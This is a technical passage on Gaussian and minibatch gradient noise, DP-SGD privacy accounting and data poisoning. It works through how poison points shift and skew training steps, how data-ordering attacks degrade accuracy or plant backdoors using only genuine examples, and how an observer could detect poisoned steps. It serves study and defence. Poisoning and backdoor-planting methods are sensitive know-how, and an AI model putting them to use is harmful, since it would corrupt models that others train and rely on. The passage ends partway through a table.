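Here C is the clipping length and z is the noise multiplier, so the noise on the average gradient has standard deviation σ = zC/B. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) explains that the noise must be large enough to mask any possible record. The learner therefore bases the noise on C, the maximum length of any example's contribution, rather than on the gradients that actually occur.

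Clipping limits the length of an example's gradient but not its direction, so the noise has to hide a contribution that could point anywhere. Gaussian noise suits this purpose partly because N(0, σ²I) has the same standard deviation, σ, in every direction. Gaussians of this form are the only distributions with independent coordinates that are unchanged by any rotation.

Another reason to use Gaussians is that a sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. If the learner adds independent noise from N(0, σ²I) at each of T steps, the total noise is N(0, Tσ²I), so there is no need to derive a new type of distribution.

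Gaussian noise also helps with privacy accounting. In an (ε, δ) guarantee, changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* uses a standard result that one step meets this guarantee, relative to its batch, if z = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, z is about 9.7. The paper's "moments accountant" tracks the total over many training steps by adding up the logarithms of certain averages of the privacy loss, as *Super-convergence and Differential Privacy* (2021) describes.

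Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, prove a similar bound in continuous time. The bound is proportional to training time and to the squared difference between the gradients on the two datasets, and inversely proportional to the noise variance. They also show that adding up the leak over training overstates it when the learner releases only the final weights, at least for smooth, strongly convex losses.

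Their algorithm adds noise with standard deviation √(2γ)σ to the weights, whereas BadGD's noise has standard deviation γσ. For γ = 0.1 these are 0.45σ and 0.1σ. The square root comes from Langevin dynamics, a model from physics that statisticians use to sample plausible weights. Over a period t, Langevin noise accumulates a variance of 2tσ² however small the steps are, so it remains in the continuous limit. BadGD's noise accumulates a variance of only γtσ², which goes to zero as γ shrinks, as it does for minibatch noise.

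In practice, DP-SGD has both sampling noise and added Gaussian noise. Once a batch is chosen, the step is exactly Gaussian. Before that, its distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, with one centre for each possible batch, and the mean of the mixture is the average clipped gradient, not the full gradient. Mandt and colleagues observe that the sum of the two noises always looks "more Gaussian" than the sampling noise alone. The added noise also covers directions in which sampling produces none. With n examples, the sampling noise, whose covariance is Σ, spans at most n − 1 independent directions, which may be far fewer than the number of weights.

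### Why theorists like equal covariances

Two Gaussians with the same covariance differ only in their means. If poison doesn't change the noise, its whole effect on the distribution of a step is one vector, −γ times the gradient shift. In the running example, the clean noisy step is N(0, 0.01σ²) and the poisoned one is N(−0.004, 0.01σ²). How easily an observer could tell them apart depends only on the size of the shift in the mean relative to the noise. If the covariance could also change, describing the poison's effect on a model with a million weights would take about 500 billion more numbers.

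This convenience also influences work on minibatch noise, where equal noise in every direction is an assumption rather than a design choice. In *Optimal Initialization Scale for Neural Networks with Locally Quadratic Loss Landscapes*, Horii and Has (2025) start from the central limit theorem and then set the noise covariance Σ to σ²I. This gives a simple formula for the long-run distribution of the weights, with probability density proportional to exp(−2BL(w)/(γσ²)). They acknowledge that a general covariance would not produce this form. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that, under the same assumption, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, γ/B, acts like a temperature, so a larger learning rate or a smaller batch spreads the weights more widely.

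Corlouer and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption on deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinear functions between them. When the labels contain no errors, sampling noise disappears once the network fits the data, because every example's gradient is then zero. Constant isotropic noise, however, keeps moving the weights. In their experiments, ordinary minibatch training concentrated the network's strongest learned component at a single value, while isotropic noise left it spread out. Gaussian noise with the true, changing covariance came closer to the minibatch result but still spread too widely. They attribute the excess spread to the time steps of their simulation.

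A simplified noise model can still lead to the right conclusion. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) studies a method that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Its main proof assumes Gaussian noise, and an appendix checks the key estimates against minibatch noise in linear regression with Gaussian inputs. For batches of two or more, the average sign responded to errors in the weights on the same scale as in the Gaussian model. Extending the whole proof to minibatch noise would take more work, because that noise changes with the weights.

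### Which reason BadGD uses

The "stochastic gradient" in BadGD is the noisy step, which is Gaussian by design, so no central limit theorem is needed to justify its form. Wang and Cheng's notation makes this somewhat hard to see. They use η for the noise vector when they define noisy gradient descent and for the learning rate in their list of attack targets, then return to γ for the learning rate when they define the worst point. They also name DP-SGD as the best example of the method, even though it clips gradients and uses minibatches.

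The remaining reason for using a Gaussian is that it is tractable, since the clean and poisoned distributions have the same covariance. Wang and Cheng nevertheless advise attackers to raise the signal-to-noise ratio partly through a "controlled increase in variance". In their model, a poison point can't change the variance, and a larger variance would lower the ratio. In minibatch training, the noise comes from the data, so poison can change its variance.

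| | Minibatch noise | Added Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Random choice of examples | Random number generator |
| Covariance of the gradient | About Σ(w)/B | σ²I |
| Equal in all directions? | Usually not | Yes |
| Depends on the data and weights? | Yes | No, once the learner has set σ |
| Gaussian in a single step? | Approximately, for large enough batches | Exactly |
| With the full dataset in every batch | Disappears | Stays the same |
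| What poison can change | Centre, spread and shape | Centre only |

Replacing σ²I with Σ/B therefore does not adapt the formulas for added noise to minibatch training, because poisoning the dataset changes Σ. In the running example, Σ is zero for the clean dataset, so all the sampling noise in the poisoned dataset comes from the attacker's point.

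## When does the Gaussian model fail, and does poison make it fail?

Minibatch noise isn't designed to be Gaussian, as added noise is, so only measurement can show how close it comes. On ordinary data, it is often close to Gaussian when batches are large and less so when they are small. A few poison points can make it much less Gaussian, and the size of the effect depends on how many of them a typical batch contains.

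### Averages over 30 images

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, plotted the gradient of one output-layer weight in a network with 800 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits, just after random initialisation. Across individual training images, the gradient's distribution had two peaks and was far from Gaussian. When they averaged the gradient over random batches of 30 images, the distribution had one peak and was nearly Gaussian, though still slightly lopsided.

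This is one weight in one untrained network, and Smith and Le offer it only as a proof of principle. They also warn that the central limit theorem may not apply if single-example gradients have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are far more common than under a Gaussian.

### The dispute over heavy tails

In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban argued that minibatch noise has heavy tails. They modelled it with α-stable distributions, a family with a tail index α between 0 and 2. At α = 2 the distribution is Gaussian. Below 2, the density at x falls only as fast as 1/|x|^(α+1), and the variance is infinite. An average of independent α-stable variables is α-stable with the same α, so larger batches would never make the noise Gaussian.

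Such noise would also change how training moves between valleys of the loss. With Gaussian noise, the weights have to climb out of a valley in many small steps, which takes a time exponential in the valley's depth. With α below 2, one large jump can carry them out, and the waiting time depends mostly on the valley's width. Şimşekli and colleagues suggested that this might explain why training seems to favour wide valleys.

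They measured α on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), by default with batches of 500. On CIFAR-10 they found values of 1.1 to 1.2 for fully connected networks. Convolutional networks large enough to perform well gave 1.0 to 1.1. Larger batches barely changed the result.

Their estimator is the weak point. They put the noise of every weight in every batch into one list, then compared the typical size of single entries with the typical size of sums of K₁ entries. If the entries are independent, α-stable and equal in scale, a typical sum is K₁^(1/α) times as large as a typical entry, so α can be calculated from the ratio. Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, objected that this method assumes the noise is α-stable. The method also treats the weights' gradients as independent and identically distributed,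 which they are not.

Pooling can make Gaussian noise look heavy-tailed. Suppose a network has a million weights with independent Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation is 1 for half of the weights and 0.001 for the other half. With 100 batches, the list has 100 million entries and K₁ is about 10,000. If the two kinds of weight are evenly mixed in the list, the noisier weights dominate every sum, while half of the single entries are tiny. The formula then gives α ≈ 1.19, which is within the range that Şimşekli and colleagues reported.

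Panigrahi and colleagues tested whether the gradient noise in several image classifiers is Gaussian. Every 100 steps, they drew 1,000 random batches, projected the noise onto 1,000 random directions and applied two standard tests. In a ResNet-18 network, the noise passed throughout training with batches of 4,096, only early in training with batches of 256, and never with batches of 32. They inferred that the noise at 32 is probably not α-stable either, because α-stable noise would stay non-Gaussian at larger batch sizes.

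A random direction combines nearly all the weights, and a sum of many loosely related quantities tends to look Gaussian even when the individual quantities are not. The tests could therefore miss non-Gaussian behaviour in a few weights, so the failures at small batch sizes are stronger evidence against the Gaussian model than the passes at large batch sizes are for it.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) explained much of the disagreement in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*. They froze the weights of a small convolutional network with 62,006 weights, drew 5,000 minibatches of 100 CIFAR-10 images, and arranged the gradients in a table with one row per weight and one column per batch. Each column shows how gradients differ between weights within one batch, while each row shows the sampling noise, which is how one weight's gradient varies from batch to batch. With randomly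 initialised weights, 81.8% of the columns were consistent with a heavy-tailed power law and 66.8% of the rows were consistent with a Gaussian. With pretrained weights, the figures were 69.2% and 56.6%. None of the rows were consistent with a power law in either case.

The heavy tails that Şimşekli and colleagues found therefore probably come largely from differences between weights. But a test at the 5% level should pass 95% of truly Gaussian rows, and fewer of Xie and colleagues' rows passed, even with batches of 1,000. They describe the test's rule backwards, but their reported p-values fit the usual reading.

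*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) also found light-tailed gradient noise in its networks, using four diagnostics that all agreed. However, *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) found a flaw in the popular Shapiro–Wilk test. Some units in a network switch off completely, so their gradient noise sits at a single value, yet the test still counted it as Gaussian. Pass rates from that test can therefore overstate how Gaussian the noise is.

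### Can the variance really be infinite?

For a fixed dataset at fixed weights, gradient noise cannot have infinite variance, because there are only finitely many gradients to draw from. If the noise did follow an infinite-variance stable distribution with tail index α = 1.1, quadrupling the batch would reduce the typical noise by only about 12%, instead of halving it. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* makes a related point about images, whose pixel values are bounded.

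Infinite variance makes more sense when every batch is new data from an unlimited source. Głowacki, Kulik and Soulier (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with mini-batching and infinite variance*, study this case for α between 1 and 2. They prove that increasing the batch size during training still helps, and can make training converge even at a constant learning rate. The suitably rescaled error in the weights then approaches an α-stable distribution instead of a Gaussian. They restrict their results to a single pass through the data because they find it unclear what heavy tails would mean for a reused dataset.

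A finite dataset can still look heavy-tailed over the range that an experiment covers, and recent work on language models often reports this:

- *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found heavy tails while training a small GPT-style model on web text, but estimated the tail index with the method of Şimşekli and colleagues.
- *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) trained a 70-million-parameter model with batches of 512 sequences, about a million tokens, and reported noise consistent with a tail index of about 1.5.
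- *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the length of the gradient error while fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters. The lengths closely matched a heavy-tailed reference distribution, and they generally grew with distance from the final weights.

The length of a Gaussian noise vector varies by only about 0.07% if the noise is equally strong in a million directions, but it varies widely if the noise is concentrated in a few. A broad histogram of lengths is therefore stronger evidence against equal noise in all directions than against Gaussian noise. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that evidence from small image classifiers carries over to language models.

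### Noise is stronger in some directions

The unevenness of the noise across directions is much less disputed. Xie and colleagues found that the variances along the noise's principal directions roughly follow a power law. With an exponent of 1.3, typical of their convolutional network, the hundredth strongest direction has about 1/400 the variance of the strongest. The spherical model Σ = σ²I describes such noise poorly, even if each component is Gaussian.

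*The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) links the uneven noise to the shape of the loss, because sampling noise near a minimum tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. The paper measures how easily the weights escape the minimum by multiplying curvature by noise variance in each direction and adding the products, so noise in steep directions counts most. Researchers often go further and treat noise covariance as proportional to curvature. Xie and colleagues found that the largest variances and the corresponding curvatures sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, and the title of *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) also suggests that the relationship is not proportional.

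Because the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, a gradient shift caused by poison can be small relative to the noise in one direction, while a shift of the same length in another direction is large relative to it.

### How poison changes the spread

The experiments above used ordinary data, but the effect of poison on the covariance follows from a short derivation. Let Δ = g_poison − g_clean, and let Σ_clean and Σ_poison be the covariances of single-example gradients within the two groups. The average gradient of the poisoned dataset is g_clean + ρΔ. The clean group's average differs from this by −ρΔ and the poison group's by (1 − ρ)Δ. Weighting the squares of these differences by the size of each group gives

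(1 − ρ)ρ² + ρ(1 − ρ)² = ρ(1 − ρ).

Adding the variation within each group gives the covariance of one random draw:

Σ_mixed = (1 − ρ)Σ_clean + ρΣ_poison + ρ(1 − ρ)ΔΔᵀ.

For a batch of B draws with replacement, the covariance is Σ_mixed/B. The last term adds variance only along the line of Δ, which is also the line along which poison shifts the mean. The shift in the mean has length ρ‖Δ‖, and the standard deviation from the last term is √(ρ(1 − ρ)/B) × ‖Δ‖. Their ratio is

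shift / added noise = √(Bρ/(1 − ρ)).

With 1% poison and batches of 10, the poison's average push is 0.32 times as large as the noise it adds. The length of Δ doesn't affect this ratio, because a longer poison gradient strengthens both equally. To make the push steadier, the attacker needs more poison points or a learner who uses larger batches.

Poison can also add noise without changing the deterministic step. In the running example at w = 1, the attacker could add the points (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0), whose gradients are −0.5 and +0.5. They cancel in the full average, so the deterministic step stays at zero and w = 1 remains the minimum. But a batch that contains only one of them still moves the weight. For batches of 10, the two points raise the standard deviation of the minibatch noise at w = 1 from zero to about 0.022. Poison can also reduce noise. If every poison point has a gradient equal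 to the clean average, the covariance is multiplied by 1 − ρ.

### One poison point in batches of ten

The shape of the noise is easy to work out for the attacker's original point, (−1, +1). At w = 1 the clean gradients are all 0 and the poison gradient is 4. The learner draws ten examples with replacement from the 100.

| Times the poison appears | Share of batches | Batch gradient | Weight after the step |
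|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.4 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 3 or more | 0.01% | 1.2 or more | 0.88 or less |

The batch gradient has a mean of 0.04, equal to the deterministic gradient, and a standard deviation of 0.126. A Gaussian with these values would put 37.5% of its probability below zero, but no batch has a negative gradient. It would also put most steps near the deterministic result of w = 0.996, which no batch produces. Nine batches in ten leave the weight unchanged, and nearly all the others move it ten times as far as the deterministic step would. Drawing without replacement makes little difference. Exactly 10% of batches then contain the poison, the standard deviation is 0.12, and the Gaussian puts 37% of its probability below zero.

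The Gaussian model matches the mean and variance of the poisoned step but almost nothing else about its distribution. The attack would leave no trace in most batches but would be obvious in a few.

A distribution can also look Gaussian even when rare events contribute much of its variance. Li and Wu (2026) give an example in *Moment-Accurate Gaussian Mixtures for Constant-Step Stochastic Approximation* that resembles rare poison, although they do not discuss attacks. A variable takes the value R with probability 1/R² and otherwise comes from a standard Gaussian. As R grows, the probability of this exception approaches zero, but the exception still contributes about half of the average square. For R = 100, it occurs on average once in 10,000 draws, so a test on 1,000 batches, the number that Panigrahi and colleagues used, would miss it about 90% of the time.

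### When the Gaussian returns

The number of poison draws in a batch has a binomial distribution with mean Bρ. Its skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a Gaussian, is

(1 − 2ρ)/√(Bρ(1 − ρ)).

The table applies this to other poison fractions and batch sizes, keeping the clean gradients at 0 and the poison gradients at 4. The learner draws examples with replacement or from a dataset much larger than the batch.

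| Poison fraction | Batch size | Average poison draws per batch | Batches with none | Skewness | Gaussian probability below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 3.1 | 37.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37% | 0.98 | 16% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 0.31 | 0.07% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 35% | 0.84 | 15% |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 0.003% | 0.27 | 0.04% |

How well the Gaussian model fits the poison's contribution depends on how many times the average batch draws a poisoned example. At around ten draws, the Gaussian becomes a reasonable approximation for most purposes. A large batch does not guarantee that many. If one example in a million is poisoned, a batch of 1,000 contains a poisoned example about once in 1,000 steps, and the batch size would have to be around 10 million for the poison's contribution to look Gaussian.

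Ordinary variation in the data can also hide the irregular shape. Suppose the clean and poison gradients each varied symmetrically around their own average, with a standard deviation of 2, while the two averages stayed 4 apart. With 1% poison and batches of 10, the skewness would fall from 3.1 to 0.02. One poison draw would still shift the batch average by 0.4, but even without poison, the batch average would have a standard deviation of about 0.63. The Gaussian model is therefore least reliable when poison is rare and its gradients are large compared with the clean noise. This often happens late in training, when a model fits its clean examples well and their gradients are small.

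### From irregular steps to irregular weights

Uneven steps can still add up to nearly Gaussian weights when the learning rate is small. In the running example, the weight's position is the sum of the drops from past poisoned batches, and the older drops have mostly faded. A smaller learning rate makes the drops fade more slowly, so more of them contribute to the sum.

In *How Accurately Can a Gaussian Approximate Stochastic Approximation Iterates?*, Haque, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how close such sums come to a Gaussian. They used the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a well-behaved process with a small constant learning rate γ, the long-run distance between the rescaled weights and a Gaussian is at most about √γ, up to a logarithmic factor. They proved that this bound's dependence on γ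 cannot be improved in general for skewed noise. In their simulations with two kinds of symmetric noise, the distance shrank faster, roughly in proportion to γ.

Rare poison produces skewed noise, so the slower rate applies. In the running example, the skewness is 3.1 in a single step. In the long-run distribution of the weight, it is 1.4 at γ = 0.1, 0.42 at γ = 0.01 and 0.13 at γ = 0.001. Dividing the learning rate by 100 removes about nine tenths of the long-run skewness.

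*Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) strengthened these results with a sharper rate in a stricter distance, for processes that contract towards a single solution. Keslin and Wu (2026), in *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD*, extended the approximation to the whole path of the weights for strongly convex losses. As the learning rate shrinks, the rescaled path approaches a Gaussian process if the gradient noise has finite variance and the loss is smooth enough. These theorems describe weights near a minimum after many small steps, so they don't cover a single poisoned step.

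Skewness matters more for Adam, a training method that scales each step by a running average of squared gradients. In *Effective Continuous Equations for Adaptive SGD*, Callisti, Romito and Triggiano (2025) derived continuous models of Adam and a similar method by assuming that sampling noise has little skewness. When they dropped this assumption in a simplified version, the noise in the weights and the noise in the running average were no longer independent. Rare, strong poison would violate the assumption because the same few batches would change both the weights and the running average.

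The size of each step matters as well. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, compared actual training steps with the usual continuous equation. They found that the equation omits a term that depends on the square of the average gradient and is of the same order in γ as the noise term it keeps. They illustrate the effect with a one-weight loss that has average curvature λ. At the minimum, the batch gradient has variance d, and the curvature itself varies between batches with variance Γ. The long-run variance of the weight is

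- γd/(λ(2 − γλ) − γΓ) for the actual steps;
- γd/(2λ − γΓ) for the continuous equation.

The difference between these formulas accounts for the 10% gap noted earlier for the dataset with labels 0.5 and 2.5, where Γ = 0. As Γ grows, the first denominator reaches zero before the second, so for some values the equation predicts a stable variance while the real variance grows exponentially. Ignashin and colleagues also argue that the weights never settle in nearly flat directions, where their variance keeps growing with the number of steps. They accept that the continuous equation is valid for infinitesimal steps, but object to using it for the learning rates people use in practice.

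An attacker can increase Γ by adding a point with a long input. Suppose the poison point in the running example has x = 15 and a wrong label. Its curvature is 2x² = 450, compared with 2 for a clean point. Leaving aside the fixed push from the wrong label, a clean batch of ten multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.8. A batch with one poison draw multiplies it by −3.68, so the weight overshoots the minimum and ends up further away. Clean batches are common enough that the distance typically shrinks by about 7% per step, but the average squared distance more than doubles per step. The weight then settles into a distribution with infinite variance, even though the dataset has only 100 points and each step has finite variance. Deterministic steps on the same data would converge, and limiting the length of inputs to 1 would block the attack.

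*The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) identifies this repeated random multiplication as the main source of heavy tails in linear regression. This mechanism also helps reconcile the earlier evidence, because light-tailed gradients can produce heavy-tailed weights, as *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* points out. In simulations of a nonlinear network, *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) found that predictions of the weights' variance were accurate for moderate batch noise but became less accurate as the noise increased and the weights' distribution developed heavier tails.

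### When the order is not random

All of these formulas assume that the learner draws each batch at random, independently of the others. Many learners instead shuffle the dataset and go through it once per pass (an epoch). In the running example, one of the ten batches in each epoch then contains the poison, and only its position is random. Starting from w = 1, the epoch ends at w = 0.96 if that batch comes last. If it comes first, the nine clean batches that follow undo most of its effect, and the epoch ends at w = 0.995. Someone who controls the order can therefore make the same poison point move w about seven times as far by the end of the epoch by putting it last rather than first.

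The order matters even when all the data are clean, because each step changes the weights at which the learner computes the next gradient. Let batches P and Q have gradients g_P and g_Q at the starting weights, and curvature matrices H_P and H_Q. After a step on P, the gradient of Q is about g_Q − γH_Q g_P. The two steps together change the weights by

−γ(g_P + g_Q) + γ²H_Q g_P.

In the opposite order, the last term is γ²H_P g_Q. Suppose w starts at 1, γ = 0.1, P is the single point (1, 2) and Q is the single point (2, 0). Training on P and then Q gives w = 0.24, and training on Q and then P gives w = 0.56. The data and the sum of the starting gradients are the same in both cases.

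Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, turned this effect into an attack. Their attacker changes no images or labels but controls part of the system that delivers data to the learner, such as the storage or the sampling software. The attacker doesn't need to see the learner's model. During the first epoch, they collect the data and train a smaller substitute model on them. In later epochs, they rank the examples by the substitute's loss and deliver them in a harmful order, such as from lowest loss to highest.

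On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained normally for 100 epochs reached 90.5% test accuracy. When the attacker regrouped examples into new batches, test accuracy fell to between 26% and 31%, depending on the ordering rule. Accuracy stayed between 78% and 80% when the attacker only reordered the original random batches. On a news-classification task, regrouping examples reduced accuracy from 91% to 57% in the worst case, while reordering whole batches had almost no effect.

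The difference suggests that the make-up of each batch matters more than the order of the batches. A random batch mixes easy and hard examples, so its gradient is a fair estimate of the full gradient. If a batch contains examples with similar losses, its gradient can point in a quite different direction. The Gaussian model relies on the average over possible draws, which then no longer describes what the learner receives. The γ² term explains how order can matter, but it probably can't account for the whole drop in accuracy, because the expansion describes plain gradient descent and omits terms that grow with the cube of the number of steps, whereas the CIFAR-10 experiment used Adam and many steps per epoch.

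Shumailov and colleagues also used ordering to plant backdoors. They searched for genuine images whose combined gradient resembled that of a batch with poisoned images, and gave those to the learner. When they had access to the learner's model, the backdoor worked 91% of the time on average, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned images. Without access, it worked 68% of the time. A filter that inspects examples one by one would not detect the attack, because every example is real and correctly labelled.

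An ordinary data poisoner can't choose the order of the examples if the learner shuffles them properly. But if the learner reads a downloaded file from top to bottom, whoever arranged the file decides which examples share a batch and which come last.

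## How much does poison change the distribution of a noisy step?

Suppose an observer sees how the weights changed after one noisy step, but not the noise. The observer knows the clean dataset D₀, the poisoned dataset D₁, the starting weights, the learning rate γ and the noise level σ. Either dataset could have produced the same change, so the observer has to guess which one was used. The accuracy of the best possible guess measures how far the poison has moved the distribution of the step.

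Privacy researchers study the same problem, but their extra example is somebody's private record and their attacker is the observer, who guesses whether the record was in the training data. They call this guess "membership inference". Their results apply to poison unchanged, because the calculation doesn't depend on who added the example or why.

### The likelihood ratio

Let u be the observed change in the weights, and let m₀ and m₁ be the deterministic steps on the clean and poisoned datasets. Then u comes from N(m₀, γ²σ²I) if the data are clean and from N(m₁, γ²σ²I) if they are poisoned. The likelihood ratio is the probability density of u under the second distribution divided by its density under the first. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds a threshold misses poison no more often than any other test with the same false-alarm rate.

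The two Gaussians have the same covariance, so their normalising constants cancel and the logarithm of the ratio is

(‖u − m₀‖² − ‖u − m₁‖²)/(2γ²σ²) = (m₁ − m₀)·(u − (m₀ + m₁)/2)/(γ²σ²).

The ‖u‖² terms also cancel, so the observer needs only the component of u along the line from m₀ to m₁. In the running example with σ = 0.1, the clean step has mean 0, the poisoned step has mean −0.004, and both have standard deviation 0.01. The log ratio is −40(u + 0.002). If the weight falls by 0.01, the log ratio is 0.32, so that fall is about 1.38 times as likely with the poison as without it, which is weak evidence of poisoning.

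The log ratio is a linear function of a Gaussian, so it is Gaussian too. Its distribution is N(−d²/2, d²) for clean data and N(d²/2, d²) for poisoned data, where

d = ‖m₁ − m₀‖/(γσ) = γ‖gradient shift‖/(γσ) = ‖gradient shift‖/σ.

The test therefore depends only on d. In *A unified interpretation of the Gaussian mechanism for differential privacy*, Kaissis, Knolle and colleagues (2021) call the worst-case value of d the sensitivity index and show that several definitions of privacy reduce to it when the noise is Gaussian.

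The learning rate cancels because it multiplies both the shift and the noise. In the running example, d is 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. Raising γ from 0.1 to 1 makes both the shift in the weight and the noise on it ten times as large, so d stays at 0.4. The cancellation depends on where the noise is added. With the Langevin noise described earlier, whose standard deviation on the weights is √(2γ)σ, the ratio would be √(γ/2) × ‖gradient shift‖/σ, and a smaller learning rate would make a poisoned step harder to distinguish from a clean one.

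d does not depend on the number of weights either, because only the noise component along the shift affects the test. With a million weights and σ = 0.1, the gradient noise has a typical length of 100, about 2,500 times the length of a shift of 0.04. But this noise is spread over a million directions, and its component along the shift has standard deviation 0.1, so d is still 0.4.

### Error rates and distances

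A false alarm means calling clean data poisoned, and a miss means calling poisoned data clean. The power of a test is the share of poisoned steps that it catches, which is one minus its miss rate. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. To keep the false-alarm rate at a, the observer sets the threshold Φ⁻¹(1 − a) standard deviations above the clean mean of the log ratio. The poisoned mean is d standard deviations higher than the clean one, so the miss rate is

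Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − d).

For d = 0.4 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the trade-off function gives a miss rate of Φ(1.645 − 0.4), or 89.3%. The best test therefore catches 10.7% of poisoned steps, while a blind guess with the same false-alarm rate would catch 5%.

The total variation distance condenses the whole curve into one number. Bhattacharyya, Feng and Srivastava (2025), in *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians*, define it as the largest difference, over all tests, between the probabilities that a test succeeds under each distribution. Here it is the largest possible gap between power and false-alarm rate. The gap is widest when the threshold lies halfway between the two means, where it equals

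Φ(d/2) − Φ(−d/2) = 2Φ(d/2) − 1.

For d = 0.4, the total variation distance is 0.159. If clean and poisoned data are equally likely beforehand, the best guess about which one produced the step is right 57.9% of the time. For small shifts, the distance is close to d/√(2π), an approximation from *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) that gives 0.160 here.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the poisoned distribution to the clean one is the average log likelihood ratio when the data are poisoned. It equals d²/2, or 0.08 in the running example. Halving d roughly halves the total variation distance but divides this divergence by four.

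These short formulas apply only when the covariances are equal. In minibatch training, poison can change the step's covariance as well as its mean, and then the total variation distance has no comparable formula, even for exact Gaussians. The best earlier closed-form estimate that Bhattacharyya and colleagues know of is only guaranteed to be within a factor of 100√2 of the true distance. They give algorithms that approximate the distance to any desired relative accuracy.

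### Gaussian differential privacy

A privacy guarantee has to cover every dataset and every person's record, so one value of d is not enough. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines a training method as μ-GDP if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, telling the method's outputs on them apart is at least as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) with a single draw. For the noisy step, μ is the largest d that any permitted pair of datasets can produce.

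The running example falls slightly short of this worst case. At w = 1, with inputs and labels between −1 and 1, the gradient of a single point lies between −0.5 and 4. Adding one point to 99 causes the largest shift if all 99 have gradients of −0.5 and the new one has a gradient of 4. The shift is then 4.5/100 = 0.045, so μ is 0.45 when σ is 0.1. The attacker's point gives only d = 0.4 because the clean gradients are zero rather than −0.5.

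Dong and colleagues suggest that μ up to 0.5 gives reasonable privacy and that 1 is borderline. At μ = 3, which they describe as basically non-private, an observer can keep both false alarms and misses at about 7%. They also prove that a μ-GDP method satisfies kμ-GDP for groups of k records. The group result matters for poisoning because we can rarely assume that an attacker will insert only one point. Ten copies of the point (−1, +1) would raise the average gradient in the running example to 40/109 = 0.37. With the same noise, d would be 3.7, and the best test would catch about 98% of poisoned steps at a 5% false-alarm rate.

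Most privacy guarantees still come as a pair (ε, δ), where the power of any test is at most e^ε × a + δ. A method satisfies μ-GDP exactly when it satisfies every pair on the curve

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2), for ε ≥ 0.

Setting μ = 0.4 and δ = 0.00001 and solving numerically gives ε ≈ 1.55. This value applies only to the pair of datasets in the running example. The guarantee for the step has to use μ = 0.45, which gives ε ≈ 1.77.

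*A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that Gaussian noise does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε when δ is zero. For d = 0.4, the best test catches poison 2.1 times as often as it raises false alarms when a is 5%, 3.6 times as often when a is 0.1%, and 5.6 times as often when a is 0.001%. The ratio keeps growing as the test becomes stricter, so no fixed e^ε can bound it. A positive δ makes a bound possible by allowing an exception for the rarest alarms.

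Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, write ε as the highest value, over all tests, of log((power − δ)/false-alarm rate) or the same expression with the two rates swapped. In the running example, the test that attains ε = 1.55 raises a false alarm on about 2 in 100,000 clean steps and catches about 11 in 100,000 poisoned ones, so the budget describes a test that almost never raises an alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the pair (1.55, 0.00001) alone would allow a power of up to 24%, more than twice the true figure.

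The gap can be far larger. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) examined a published image classifier trained with DP-SGD. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, no test could have power above 61%, but the single (ε, δ) pair for the same training run gave a bound of 99.95%. On their measure of error, one value of μ matched the exact trade-off curve to within 0.1%, while the pair had an error of 21.7%. They also point out that values of ε at different δ are not comparable. A method with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

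The table varies only the noise in the running example. Its values of ε for d = 0.1, 1 and 2 come from Kulynych and Honkela.

| Noise σ | d | Power at 5% false alarms | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler divergence | ε at δ = 0.00001 | Average weight after the poisoned step |
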